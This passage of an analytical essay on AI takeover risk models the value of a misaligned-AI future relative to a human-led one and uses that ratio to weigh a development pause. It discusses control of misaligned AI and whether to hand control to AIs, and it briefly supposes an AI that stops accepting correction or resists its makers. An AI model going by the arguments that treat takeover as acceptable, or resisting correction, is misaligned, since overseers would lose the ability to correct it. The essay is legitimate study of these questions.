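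Barnett and Shah also meant different things by "unaligned". Barnett was thinking of AIs that developers had worked hard to align, with incomplete success. Shah said he might well agree about such AIs, but he would call that fairly successful alignment. For a decision about a pause, the relevant AI is the one that would take over without a pause. The better ordinary alignment work seems to be going, the more plausible it is that this AI would be the kind Barnett had in mind.

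Barnett suspects that many people who put *f* low are simply partial to their own species. Greenblatt tested this on himself by imagining three societies: humans much like us; humans genetically fixed on making as many paperclips as possible, who care about nothing else for its own sake; and aliens who differ from us in almost every way but have something like morality and altruism, to about the same degree as we do. He would be almost equally happy to see the humans like us or the aliens inherit the universe, and quite unhappy if the paperclip makers did. So his low figure for AIs comes from a prediction about what they would want, and evidence about real AIs could change it.

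### How good would the human-led future be?

*Better Futures* is mostly about *h*. MacAskill thinks that we have a better than 80 per cent chance of getting through this century without a catastrophe, and that if we do, we should expect a future less than a tenth as good as the best feasible one. By "best feasible" he means a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. On those numbers, removing all risk of catastrophe would gain 2 per cent of the best future's value, while perfecting the futures in which we survive would gain 72 per cent, or 36 times as much.

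The calculation assigns roughly zero value to a misaligned takeover. If *h* is 0.1, that assumption needs more support than it gets, because even a small *a* makes *f* large. If AIs would reach only 5 per cent of the best future, *f* would be 0.5. If every catastrophe in MacAskill's example were a takeover of this kind, preventing them all would then gain 1 per cent instead of 2, and improving the futures without a takeover would be 72 times as valuable as preventing takeovers. Dropping the assumption would therefore strengthen his case for working on better futures.

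The essays also leave room for an *f* well above 1. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a society run by AIs could reach a near-best future if the AIs converged on the right moral view and wanted to act on it. "Near-best" means at least 90 per cent of the best feasible value, so *f* would be at least 9 if *h* is 0.1. Even a small chance of this matters. If the chance is 2 per cent and the AIs' future is otherwise worthless, *a* is about 0.018 and *f* is about 0.18. When only a narrow range of futures is near-best and most futures fall outside it, *f* is roughly the AIs' chance of reaching a near-best future divided by ours.

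Pessimism about humanity doesn't necessarily imply a high *f*. *Better Futures* gives two reasons for a low *h*, and they push *f* in opposite directions. A near-best future is a narrow target, which lowers *f*, and people probably won't aim at it well, which raises *f*. In the earlier example, ten factors multiply, humans score 0.8 on each, AIs score 0.7, and *f* is 0.26. If people aim worse and score 0.75, *f* rises to 0.5. If the target is instead narrower, so that twenty factors matter, *h* falls to about 0.01 and *f* falls to 0.07, because AIs also score lower than humans on each added factor.

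MacAskill points out that a world which needs saving from catastrophe is more likely than average to be badly coordinated, so its future is probably worse than average too. This applies to a pause, which prevents a takeover only in worlds that were heading for one. If *h* is 0.06 in those worlds instead of 0.1, and *a* is 0.02, then *f* is 0.33 instead of 0.2. But a world that agrees on a pause and keeps to it has shown some ability to coordinate, which is a reason to expect a better future for it.

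Human values will also change whatever happens. Barnett noted that utilitarianism barely existed as a body of thought 500 or 1,000 years ago, and asked why people who fear that AIs will have different values aren't equally afraid of their great-grandchildren. Shah said he would fear them if he expected them to glorify war and slavery, but that he shares much more with future humans than with an unaligned AI. That seems right about the next few generations, but it's less clear after a million years, and nearly all of the value in the calculation comes later than that.

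### Handing over on purpose

If *f* can be high for some AIs, people might deliberately hand control to one of them. Christiano called an unaligned AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control than take a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If extinction is worth nothing, the gamble is worth 0.9 times as much as aligned AI, so a good successor is an AI with an *f* of at least 0.9.

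He thought such AIs were possible and gave an admittedly bizarre example. We would simulate the Earth and wait for evolution to produce an intelligent species. Shortly before its civilisation reached our level, we would show it the real world and give it control. If every civilisation in the universe did this, each would lose its own planet but gain someone else's, and all would avoid the 10 per cent risk. But selfish civilisations would keep their own planet and accept another. So we would first test whether the new species would make the same offer in our place, and hand over control only if it would. If one species in ten passed, we would need to run about ten simulations.

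Christiano called the plan "completely insane" and hopelessly impractical. One commenter objected that, even in principle, working out how an alien society would behave might be as hard as alignment itself. But the argument doesn't depend on anyone carrying out the plan. It is meant to show that an AI can have goals its makers never chose and still be a decent successor, because it came about in much the same way as we did and would treat others as we'd want to be treated. He guessed at the time that a suitable successor could recover about a quarter of the value lost by building unaligned AI, though he thought more work on the question might move the figure to zero or above 90 per cent.

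An AI that seizes power has passed no such test. Two other arguments for giving AIs a large role also concern AIs that someone has built to behave well. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that there may be norms among powerful civilisations elsewhere, and that insisting on our own at all costs may be "objectionable and unwise". He wants people to create a superintelligence that respects those norms. An essay in Forethought's newsletter defends handing over to AIs that pursue the good, arguing that they only have to do better than a default future that is likely to be poor. A misaligned AI might not care about cosmic norms or the good.

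These proposals bear on whether *f* could exceed 1, because people who control aligned AI can still hand some or all of the universe to a better successor later. The essay in Forethought's newsletter describes a compromise in which present-day values govern the space around us and distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible. If people would agree to something like that whenever it was a good idea, the aligned future would contain most of what was attractive about the AIs' future, and *f* could hardly be above 1.

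Barnett doesn't find this reassuring, since it assumes that the people in charge would choose well. Greenblatt accepts that the option is only as good as their judgement. But he says that if he shared Barnett's low opinion of how humans will spend their resources, he would campaign for humanity to give most of its resources to an AI whose moral views nearly everyone could accept as reasonable. Someone with that aim would still have reason to worry about a takeover, because the AI that took over is unlikely to be the one they would have picked.

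## What should be done when the fraction is unknown?

Barnett's answer is to take no side. In a later forum discussion, a commenter objected that he had given no evidence for treating an AI civilisation as comparable in value to a human one. He replied that it could turn out far better or far worse, that we have little information either way, and that neither should be the default until better evidence arrives. (The calculations in this section are this reference's own, except where it names a source.)

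### Does ignorance make the two futures equal?

Someone unsure of *f* has to decide using its expected value, or average. Barnett's argument removes the long-run case for a pause only if that average is almost exactly 1.

Suppose *f* is equally likely to be 0 or 2. Its average is then 1, and preventing a takeover gains nothing in expectation. If the odds are 51 to 49 in favour of 0, the average falls to 0.98. A ten-year pause that halves a 20 per cent risk of takeover then gains 0.2 per cent of the future's value, which is 200,000 times the loss from galaxies becoming unreachable during the pause, at Bostrom's rate. If the odds are 51 to 49 in favour of 2, the average is 1.02, and the same cut in risk loses 0.2 per cent of the future's value.

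Background risk makes a pause harder to justify. If that risk is 0.1 per cent a year, waiting ten years loses about one per cent of the future's value, so the pause is worthwhile only if the average fraction is below 0.9. That requires odds of 55 to 45, which is still only a slight lean on a question with so many arguments on each side. At even odds the pause is a mistake, because it loses some value and gains none. So if Barnett means that the two futures are equal in expectation, his argument counts against pausing. If he means that nobody should judge between them, it counts neither for nor against. Shah made a similar complaint about the 2024 essay. He would have agreed with a post that only warned readers that alignment work might do harm, but this one seemed meant to turn them against a pause.

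Ignorance sometimes justifies treating two things as equal. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. Helping her might, through some unlikely chain of events, lead to the birth of a murderous dictator. But so might not helping her, and each story about one choice is matched by an equally plausible story about the other, so the two possibilities cancel out.

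Greaves contrasts this with "complex" cluelessness, where we have real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For example, giving out bed nets saves children from malaria, which also changes the size of the population. There are arguments that the world has too many people and arguments that it has too few, but the two sets of arguments aren't symmetrical. Greaves thinks no plausible principle requires us to give two claims equal probability just because the arguments are inconclusive.

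The comparison between humans and AIs is mostly of this second kind. Barnett suggested that AIs might want to reproduce more than humans do, which a total utilitarian would welcome. Shah answered that they might want to reproduce less, since most humans have at least one child. Those two possibilities cancel fairly well. But Barnett also suggested that AIs might lack the human intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism, and Shah answered that they might lack the utilitarian ones too. An AI that lacked both would be no use to a utilitarian, so lacking one doesn't offset lacking the other.

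Someone who wants to spread probability evenly must still choose which quantity to spread it over. Suppose neither future is more than twice as good as the other, so that *f* lies between 0.5 and 2. If every value of *f* in that range is equally likely, the average is 1.25. It would be just as natural to treat every value of 1/*f*, which is how many times as good the human future is, as equally likely, and then the average of *f* is 0.92. Someone who uses the first average should oppose the pause that halves the risk, while someone who uses the second should accept up to about eight years of it. Greaves notes that this problem often arises with continuous quantities.

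In the discussion with Barnett, one reply was that people who are uncertain about the ratio should use wide error bars. Error bars can be wide without being centred on 1. For example, someone who thinks every value of *f* from −1 to 1.5 is equally likely is very uncertain, but the average of those values is 0.25.

Another reply was that shared genes and culture tie the next generation's values to ours much more closely than anything ties an AI's. A commenter added that we judge the two futures by a standard that comes from humans, so we should expect a mind that doesn't share it to score worse. Barnett repeated that human data will shape the AIs. He also pointed out that "human values" covers many people who disagree, and suggested reading the usual arguments with "North American values" in place of "human values".

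That is a good test for partiality to one's own species, but it doesn't restore the symmetry. A utilitarian from North America can point to utilitarians elsewhere, but nobody can yet point to an AI that would use a galaxy's resources to make other minds happy. Until someone can, it seems reasonable to favor the human future, though it is much less clear by how much.

### When nobody can assign an expected value

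Even a rough average may be more precise than the evidence justifies. Greaves explores the idea that, in cases of complex cluelessness, a rational person should hold a set of probability functions, one for each seemingly acceptable way of weighing the evidence. For *f*, these might give averages ranging from 0.1 to 1.2, with no reason to favour any point in that range. Only some of these averages would support a pause.

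Greaves sets out several rules for acting on such a set. A liberal rule allows an act unless some alternative is better on every function in the set, so it would allow both pausing and not pausing. A restrictive rule forbids an act if some alternative is better on even one function, so it would forbid both. Mogensen (2019) argues in *Maximal cluelessness* that the liberal rule is in tension with many priorities that effective altruists have proposed, because the indirect effects of our actions are so important and so hard to predict.

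The obvious answer is to make a best guess and act on it. According to *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2023), Greaves calls this the "sceptical response" and allows that it may be correct, while Mogensen suggests it is naive.

*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) applies the problem to AI, using the example of AI control, the attempt to keep AI systems from doing damage even if they are misaligned. In the example, control work makes a future run by rogue AIs two percentage points less likely. One of those points goes to a future run by fairly benevolent humans, and nearly all of the rest goes to outcomes worth nothing. If the rogue AIs' future is worth 0.7 and the humans' future is worth 2, the work raises expected value by 0.0058. If the humans' future is worth only 0.2, the work lowers expected value by 0.0122. In this report's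 terms, *f* is 0.35 in the first case and 3.5 in the second.

DiGiovanni admits that these numbers are arbitrary, and argues that we have no good reason to settle on narrower ranges. Control work might also raise the risk it is meant to lower, for instance by making AI companies complacent. Greaves and MacAskill, whom DiGiovanni quotes, are far more confident. They doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which work on AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100.

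We make decisions with incomplete information all the time, so the argument needs some limit on when it applies. *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that it is unclear when we understand a problem well enough to trust a best guess. In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) offers the criterion that two options are incomparable when the choice between them depends on arbitrary decisions about how to fill in the details.

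That criterion gives different results for different pauses. Suppose someone thinks the average of *f* could reasonably be anything from 0.1 to 0.8, and puts background risk at 0.1 per cent a year. A ten-year pause that cuts the risk of misaligned AI from 20 to 10 per cent is worthwhile anywhere in that range, so they don't need to know *f* to judge it. If the pause cuts the risk only to 19 per cent, it is worthwhile only when the average is below about 0.16, so they are clueless about it. They would be clueless about the first pause too only if they also considered averages above 0.9 reasonable.

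Some people will need another basis for deciding what to do. *A case for ignoring unawareness* sets out a pragmatic response, which is that we may as well assume the argument for cluelessness is wrong, because if it is right, we have no good reason to do anything in particular. DiGiovanni replies that we have other reasons for acting, such as honesty and compassion, which would decide the matter if the argument were right.

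Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, propose setting aside the consequences one is clueless about and deciding based on the rest. They think this favours helping people in the near term. The main objection is that this method can rank options in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. *Axiological Cluelessness* also favours the near term, finding that under strong ignorance about whether the long-term future is good, certain global health charities are more cost-effective than reducing existential risk.

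Barnett comes close to bracketing when he treats alignment as roughly neutral for the far future and judges a pause by its effect on people alive now. But bracketing is only for consequences whose sign one can't judge at all. Someone who thinks a takeover would have a 60 per cent chance of making the future worse, and that the effect would be about equally large whether good or bad, has an estimate and should use it.

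### Averaging ratios

People who do have an estimate can still go wrong in combining the possibilities. Recall that *f* = *a*/*h*, where *a* is the value of the misaligned future and *h* that of the human-led one. Suppose two cases are equally likely:

| | *a* | *h* | *a*/*h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Case 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

A human-led future is worth 0.75 on average and a misaligned one 0.5, so preventing a takeover gains 0.25. The formulas should therefore use the ratio of these averages, 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67, as *f*. Using the average ratio, which is 1, would wrongly imply that preventing a takeover gains nothing.

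The same mistake produces the two-envelope paradox. Someone puts money in one envelope and twice as much in another, shuffles them and gives you one. Call the amount in yours *x*. The other holds either 2*x* or half of *x*, with equal probability, which seems to average 1.25*x*, so you should swap. Yet the same reasoning would then tell you to swap back. *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox* (Ackermans, 2025) explains that one version of the argument fails because *x* is a unit whose size varies. It is larger when swapping loses money than when swapping gains money, so the losses are measured in bigger units than the gains. Comparing the expected amounts in the two envelopes, which are equal, avoids the problem.

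In the table, the 2 in the second case is measured against a human-led future that is only half as good as in the first, so averaging the ratios gives the second case too much influence. This tends to happen whenever people get a high *f* because they expect a human-led future to go badly. For instance, suppose a misaligned AI would achieve 1 per cent of the best possible future. Then *f* is about 0.04 on the most optimistic of the Forethought estimates, which puts the human-led future at 27 per cent of the best possible one, and 0.23 on the most pessimistic, which puts it at about 4 per cent. Averaging the two human-led values before dividing gives an *f* of about 0.06, roughly half the average of the two ratios.

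### Moral theories without a common unit

The remedy works only if the two cases can be measured on the same scale. They can be if the uncertainty is about facts, such as how many minds each civilisation would create, but they may not be if it is about ethics.

Suppose the two cases are moral theories. On the first, only feelings count, and the AIs have none, so their future is worth 0 and the human-led one is worth 1. On the second, satisfied preferences count, and the AIs' future is twice as good as the human-led one. To average across the theories, we need to know how much a human-led future is worth on the second theory compared with the first.

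| Human-led future on the second theory (worth 1 on the first) | Combined *f* |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 |

Every row describes the same two theories with the same probabilities. Multiplying all of a theory's values by ten doesn't change what it recommends, so we can't tell from the theories themselves which row is right.

Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* draws this distinction between factual and moral uncertainty, and treats the second kind as insoluble. In one example, Jim has a happy childhood and then dies of cancer at 23. A traditional utilitarian thinks his happiness outweighed his suffering ten to one, and a negative utilitarian thinks the reverse. Averaging their views makes his life bad overall if they agree on the value of his happiness, but good overall if they agree on the badness of his suffering.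 A disagreement about how to weigh suffering could change the sign of *f* in the same way.

One could fix the scale by something people know at first hand, such as how bad a particular pain feels, and treat the theories as rival accounts of it. One could also avoid comparing the theories, perhaps by rescaling them so that their values vary by the same amount. The philosopher Gustafsson shows that such methods can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory.

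Reducing Suffering prefers a "moral parliament", in which factions representing each theory bargain over resources. This suits a charity budget better than a pause, which can't be divided because the whole world either pauses or doesn't. Still, a faction that expected little value from a misaligned AI future might secure a pause by promising the other faction a share of the galaxies afterwards.

### When risk reduction and the fraction are linked

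Multiplying two averages can also give the wrong answer. Suppose that in half of the possible worlds a pause would cut the risk of a takeover by two percentage points and a takeover would destroy everything, so *f* is 0. In the other half, the pause would do nothing and *f* is 1. The benefit is two points in the first half and zero in the second, so it averages one point. Multiplying the average cut of one point by the average of 1 − *f*, which is 0.5, gives only half a point. At a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, waiting ten years adds about one point of risk, which a benefit of one point would roughly offset but a benefit of half a point would not.

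The general formula is

average benefit = average Δ*p* × (1 − average *f*) − covariance of Δ*p* and *f*

where the covariance is negative if a pause helps most in the worlds where *f* is lowest. Another way to put it is that the relevant *f* is the average over the takeovers a pause would prevent. In the example, all of those have an *f* of zero.

Greenblatt and Barnett disagree about both how much a pause would lower the risk and the value of *f*. Greenblatt thinks a short pause could halve a 25 per cent risk, and puts *f* at around 0.2. Barnett thinks a pause would barely lower the risk, and on a total utilitarian view he puts *f* near 1. Someone who gives each of them a 50 per cent chance of being right might average Δ*p* to 6.25 points and *f* to 0.6, and get a benefit of 2.5 points. The correct figure is 5, because the benefit is 10 points if Greenblatt is right and almost zero if Barnett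 is. Averaging Δ*p* and *f* separately gives too low a figure because Greenblatt's large cut in risk comes with his low *f*.

The link could also go the other way. Perhaps a few more years of research would fix AIs that are nearly aligned, but no amount of work would fix truly alien ones. A pause would then mostly prevent the milder takeovers. If the first half of the worlds had an *f* of 1 and the second half an *f* of 0, with the same cuts in risk as before, the benefit would be zero.

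The values *a* and *h* may also be linked. DiGiovanni assumes for simplicity that the values of the different futures vary independently, so a rogue AI's future could be worth 1 while a benevolent human one is worth 0.2. On those ranges, *f* could be anything from 0 to 5. But some of the uncertainty affects both futures, such as whether digital minds can be happy. If the AIs' future were always worth half as much as the human one, we could be unsure of both values and still know that *f* was 0.5.

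### Small chances of extreme outcomes

When *f* is unknown, the calculation should use its average across all the possibilities rather than its most likely value. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that *f* is 0.3 and a 10 per cent chance that it is −2, because the AIs' civilisation contains suffering on an enormous scale. The average is 0.07. Preventing a takeover then gains 0.93, a third more than the 0.7 given by the most likely value, and the optimal pause is about three years longer if research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year.

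Less likely but worse outcomes can matter even more. A 1 per cent chance that *f* is −100 would bring the average *f* down to about −0.7. Whether a value as low as −100 makes sense depends on how much suffering a civilisation could contain and how heavily one weighs it.

A human-led future could also go terribly wrong. Its rulers might be cruel, or a hostile AI might threaten to torture the minds its rulers care about. If the aligned future also has a 10 per cent chance of being worth −2, and is otherwise worth 1, its average value falls to 0.7. Preventing a takeover then gains 0.63, less than if we ignored the extremes on both sides. Anyone who argues for a pause because of the danger of vast suffering therefore has to show that the danger is greater under misaligned AI.

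Very good outcomes can raise the average of *f* misleadingly, because *f* can be very high only if the human-led future is poor. A 10 per cent chance that *f* is 9, instead of −2, raises the average to 1.17, which seems to remove the case for preventing a takeover. But suppose *h* is 0.1 and *a* is 0.9 in the 10 per cent case, and *h* is 0.5 and *a* is 0.15 otherwise. The average of *a* divided by the average of *h* is then 0.49. A very negative *f* doesn't require a poor human-led future, because *a* can fall far below zero even when *h* is high.

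### Keeping the choice open

Not knowing *f* might be a reason to keep humans in control, because they could still hand the universe over to AIs later but could not take it back after a takeover. For this reason, one commenter on Barnett's 2024 essay thought total utilitarians should generally support alignment work, and potentially a pause, even if they expected the two futures to be equally good.

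How much this is worth depends on how people would choose. Suppose again that *f* is 0 or 2 at even odds, and that people who keep control eventually find out which. Suppose too that they would hand over with probability *q* if *f* is 2, and with probability *e*, by mistake, if it is 0. Keeping control is then worth

1 + 0.5(*q* − *e*)

while a takeover is worth 1 on average. If people always chose correctly, keeping control would be worth 1.5, and the break-even length of a pause that halves a 20 per cent risk would be about 35 years at a background risk of 0.1 per cent. If they handed over 30 per cent of the time when they should and 10 per cent of the time when they shouldn't, it would be about nine years. If they were equally likely to hand over in either case, the option would be worthless.

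The formula supports Barnett's objection that the argument assumes humans will choose well, because the option's value comes entirely from the gap between *q* and *e*. If people spend most of their resources on themselves, as he expects, *q* will be small. That seems plausible, as rulers seldom give up power because somebody else would use it better. But people wouldn't have to give up everything, since handing over half of the universe whenever *f* turned out to be 2 would gain half as much as handing over all of it.

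Barnett also denies that waiting is neutral. Everyone alive will die and be replaced by another generation whatever happens, so he sees the choice as one between two kinds of replacement. In his view, calling one of them "keeping our options open" assumes that human values are special.

In another forum discussion, Charbel Raphael argues that the two sides aren't symmetric, because extinction removes every chance to correct a mistake, while survival preserves it. This argument is convincing for an asteroid strike but weaker for an AI takeover, since the AIs in charge might also be able to correct mistakes. A reader of Barnett's essay suggested a version that doesn't depend on species, in which the thing to avoid is a badly designed AI that takes over early and prevents anything better from developing. On that version, it matters a great deal whether whoever takes control can still change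 their mind. An AI that could never revise its goals would be a bad risk even if those goals looked fairly good at the start, and so would a human government that used aligned AI to make its own ideology permanent.

An aligned AI launched tomorrow would keep the option open just as well as one launched in ten years, so a pause adds to the option's value mainly by making alignment more likely. A pause would also give people time to study *f* before launching an AI. So little research has been done on *f* that a little more could change the estimates considerably. The effect on the decision would depend on how far the estimates moved. If the research moved someone's average from 0.2 to 0.4, their optimal pause would shorten by about three years. If it moved the average above 1, they would have no long-run reason to prevent a takeover.

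## Does a pause change the long-run outcome or only postpone it?

The formulas so far assume that if a pause prevents a takeover, the benefit lasts as long as civilisation does. Barnett disputes this in his 2026 essay. Because control may pass to AIs eventually whatever anyone does, he thinks a case for a pause based on the far future has to show that it would put the world on a permanently better course, not just keep biological organisms in charge for longer. He calls that an extraordinarily strong claim. Experts with plenty of data still disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty or thirty years, and this claim is about effects over billions of years.

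Others who doubt that the benefit would last point to value drift, the gradual change in what people want from one generation to the next. Alignment wouldn't by itself prevent this drift, and people's intentions could change so much that the future looked nothing like the one the pause was meant to protect.

### The value of a benefit that may not last

Let *s* be the chance that the difference between an aligned and a misaligned launch persists. (This model and the calculations below are this reference's own, except where the text names a source.) A pause then gains *s*Δ*p*(1 − *f*), and the short formula for the break-even pause becomes

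*T* ≈ *s*Δ*p*(1 − *f*) / *c*

If *s* is 1 per cent, Bostrom's ten million years falls to 100,000. At *f* = 0, a ten-year pause that cuts the risk by one percentage point would still be worthwhile unless *s* were below one in a million. If lost galaxies were the only downside of waiting, Barnett would have to be almost certain that the benefit would fade in order to reject such a pause.

He can be much less certain if other catastrophes could strike during the wait. The go-ahead rate becomes *bV*/(*s*(1 − *f*)), so lowering *s* from 100 per cent to 1 per cent raises the rate a hundredfold if *V* stays the same. With a 20 per cent misalignment risk, a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year and an *f* of 0, the rate rises from 0.08 to 8 percentage points a year. To justify a one-year pause, research would then have to remove two-fifths of the misalignment risk in that year. With the same initial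 risks, a ten-year pause that halves the misalignment risk is worthwhile only if *s* is above 8 per cent when *f* is 0, or above 18 per cent when *f* is 0.5.

Keeping *V* the same means that a future in which the difference has faded is as good, on average, as the result of launching today. But Barnett has something more specific in mind, which is that AIs end up in control anyway. If their future is worth *f* whenever it begins, the expected value of a launch is only

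*V* = *s*[1 − *p*(1 − *f*)] + (1 − *s*)*f*

and a plague that strikes before launch destroys less. The table gives the go-ahead rate in percentage points a year on each assumption.

| Retained fraction *f* | Benefit certain to last | 1% chance it lasts, *V* unchanged | 1% chance it lasts, otherwise AIs take control later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 8 | 0.08 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 18 | 10 |
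| 0.9 | 0.98 | 98 | 90 |

In the first row, someone who thinks AI control is worthless, and is 99 per cent sure that it's coming, should wait exactly as long as someone who expects human control to last forever. This is because nearly everything they care about depends on the remaining 1 per cent chance. Waiting puts only that small amount of value at risk, and research during the wait improves it by the same proportion as it would if human control were certain to last. So the objection that a pause merely postpones AI control has no force for people who put *f* at zero, and has real force only for people who think AI control would be worth a good deal, as Barnett does.

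The difference might also fade gradually. Suppose it halves every 10,000 years, in a civilisation that lasts a billion years and produces the same value every year. The total benefit is then about 1/70,000 of what it would be if the difference were permanent. A 1 per cent chance of a permanent difference is worth nearly 700 times as much as this fading benefit. Whether something could stop values from drifting therefore matters much more than how quickly they usually drift.

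### Could anything last that long?

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that something could soon have a lasting effect on the long-run outcome. Constant change throughout history doesn't show that change will continue, just as a roulette ball's motion doesn't show that it will never settle into a slot. Rulers have lost control of the future because they died, because they couldn't choose their successors' values, and because institutions drifted from what their founders wanted. Advanced AI could remove all three limits.

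A dominant government that wants its constitution to last could train an AI to understand and enforce it, and give the AI control of the police and the army. It could store copies of the AI in many places so that no accident could destroy them all. As the working copies learn and change, it could reload the original to check that they still have the same goals. Forethought compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant. Two rival powers could use the same method to enforce a treaty.

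The technology needn't be ready when a government first takes power. A regime secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure the next forty. The essay's author calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. That isn't an estimate of *s*, but it is hard to reconcile with an *s* close to one in a million.

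A reader of *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a Forethought post, thinks that the power to redesign oneself and one's descendants would lead to something more like faster evolution than stability. Some groups would lock in their values, but they would lose to groups that kept the ability to change. This objection is persuasive as long as the groups compete. A world government would have no competitors, and if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, a group that stopped changing could keep its territory despite competition.

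Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, gives another reason for doubt. Technological breakthroughs have often upset the balance of power, and advanced AI will bring many in a short time. A commenter suggested that the first missions to other galaxies would lock in the values of whoever settles them. Hutchinson replied that later, faster probes might overtake the early ones.

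Still, a takeover differs from a housing policy because an AI that seized power would be among the first to have the tools for making control permanent. Those tools would arrive with very capable AI or soon after it. If a pause prevents that takeover, it changes who is in charge when control might first become permanent.

Preventing one takeover doesn't make human control permanent, though, because people would have to keep preventing takeovers for as long as they wanted to stay in charge. In one forum thread, a sceptic about strong forms of lock-in thought that even a century of extra alignment research would make lock-in only slightly more likely. They also leaned against aiming for it, because a regime that could preserve today's values forever might also decay and stifle innovation. A high *s* could therefore weaken the case for a pause in one way, since whatever protects an aligned future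 from later takeovers could also prevent people from correcting its mistakes, which would make that future worth less.

### Is extinction different?

Hutchinson considers extinction a much clearer case of lock-in than a change in who holds power. Extinction with no successor is permanent, but an AI regime might reform or fall, and a human regime might hand power to AIs.

But the effect of preventing extinction can also be temporary. Ben Millwood replied to Hutchinson that saving humanity this century only delays its end unless the risk later falls to almost nothing and stays there. As a commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* noticed, a one in 10,000 chance of extinction each century leaves practically no chance of surviving for ten billion years, and humanity would last another million years on average. People who expect the risk to fall usually say that no single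 disaster could reach everyone once civilisation has spread through space. Millwood pointed out that distance might protect ideas and social structures just as well. So anyone who relies on space settlement to make survival permanent can't easily dismiss the possibility that it would also make human or AI control permanent.

Forethought also argues that anyone who thinks it's hopeless to predict which civilisations would be better than others has no long-term reason to prevent an AI takeover, since some civilisation would exist either way. Barnett would agree. But Forethought adds that anyone who feels able to prefer a human civilisation to an AI one should, to be consistent, also be willing to ask whether American or Chinese dominance would be better for the far future.

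### When waiting changes what the AIs would do

A pause might also change *f*. If it lowers the risk by Δ*p* and raises the retained fraction by Δ*f*, subtracting the expected value before the pause from the value after it gives a gain of

Δ*p*(1 − *f*) + (*p* − Δ*p*)Δ*f*

The first term is the familiar gain from preventing takeovers. The second is the gain from takeovers that still happen but turn out less badly.

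Suppose *p* is 20 per cent and waiting raises *f* from 0.15 to 0.25, Barnett's 2023 figures for an unaligned AI built tomorrow and one built in a century. Even if the risk doesn't fall at all, the pause adds 2 per cent of the future's value, the same gain as cutting the risk by about 2.4 percentage points with *f* at 0.15. If *p* is 90 per cent, the same rise in *f* adds 9 per cent. People who think alignment is nearly hopeless therefore have the most reason to work on what a misaligned AI would want.

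However, at a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the expected loss from other catastrophes over a century of waiting would be about four times the gain from the rise in *f*. For that rise alone to justify waiting, *f* would have to increase by about 0.04 every ten years.

Research could plausibly achieve that, though nobody has shown that it would. MacAskill wants developers to give advanced AI good, reflective values as well as a willingness to accept correction. If an AI stopped accepting correction, it might still have good values. Greenblatt expects that changes to training could make AIs' motives predictably better, and has said he may eventually decide this is a better use of effort than preventing takeovers.

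There may be a trade-off, because an AI with firm values of its own might have more reason to resist its makers. In the example above, raising *f* from 0.15 to 0.25 would be worthwhile only if it added less than about 2.7 percentage points to the risk.

Work on AI welfare could also raise *f*. If researchers learned which designs can suffer, developers could avoid building them, and an AI that later took over might be less likely to suffer or to create copies of itself that suffer. But the AI would design any other minds it made, so this research would help them only if the AI cared whether they suffered.

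A pause could lower *f* if it let a less careful developer finish first. In the earlier example of a careless rival, each year of waiting adds 1.5 percentage points of misalignment risk, which loses 0.75 per cent of the future's value if *f* is 0.5 for both developers' AIs. If the rival's AI would preserve none of that value, the loss rises to 2 per cent. Someone who expects the leading developer's AI to preserve a fair amount of value even if misaligned may therefore have more reason to worry about losing the lead than someone who expects all misaligned AIs to be equally bad.

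The training method could change too. After a long pause, someone might build advanced AI without first training it on human writing, perhaps by training it from the start to win at strategy games. Such an AI would probably have a lower *f*.

Sometimes *f* falls even though no outcome gets worse. Suppose half of a 20 per cent risk comes from nearly aligned AIs whose future would be worth 0.5, and half from alien ones whose future would be worth nothing. If a pause fixes only the first kind, the risk halves and *f* drops from 0.25 to 0. The formula gives a gain of 7.5 − 2.5, or 5 per cent. This is correct because the pause prevented ten points of takeovers that would each have lost half the future's value.

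### When waiting changes the aligned future

At a 20 per cent risk of misalignment, the aligned future is four times as likely as the misaligned one, so a change in its value matters four times as much as an equal change in the value of the misaligned future. If a pause made the aligned future 2.5 per cent worse, that would cancel the gain from raising *f* by 0.1. On Barnett's own figures, a pause makes the aligned future 50 per cent worse over the century, a loss twenty times as large as that gain.

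A pause could do as much good by improving the aligned future as by reducing the risk of misalignment. On MacAskill's figures, raising the value of the future we get if we survive from 10 per cent of what is possible to 12.5 per cent is as good as removing every risk to survival. At *f* = 0, a pause that left the misalignment risk at 20 per cent but made the aligned future a quarter better would therefore be as good as one that solved alignment completely.

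It is less clear what would make the long-run outcome better. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that different groups may divide up space roughly in proportion to their power when settlement begins. If so, giving people with better moral views slightly more influence at that point would make the whole future slightly better. A pause could give people time to agree on fair rules for dividing space, or give dictators time to claim a larger share. *How to Make the Future Better* discusses AI rights, the governance of space and slowing the jump in AI capabilities, but describes its proposals as only potential actions at this stage.

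These changes could also fade. Anyone who discounts the benefit of preventing a takeover because its effects may not last should be equally sceptical that a pause would make the world permanently more authoritarian.

### Catastrophes that leave no AI behind

Some AI catastrophes wouldn't produce an AI civilisation at all. A system might help someone make a pandemic that killed everyone before any AI could maintain its own power stations and factories. If a share *e* of AI catastrophes are of this kind, and they leave nothing of value, the effective retained fraction is

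(1 − *e*)*f*

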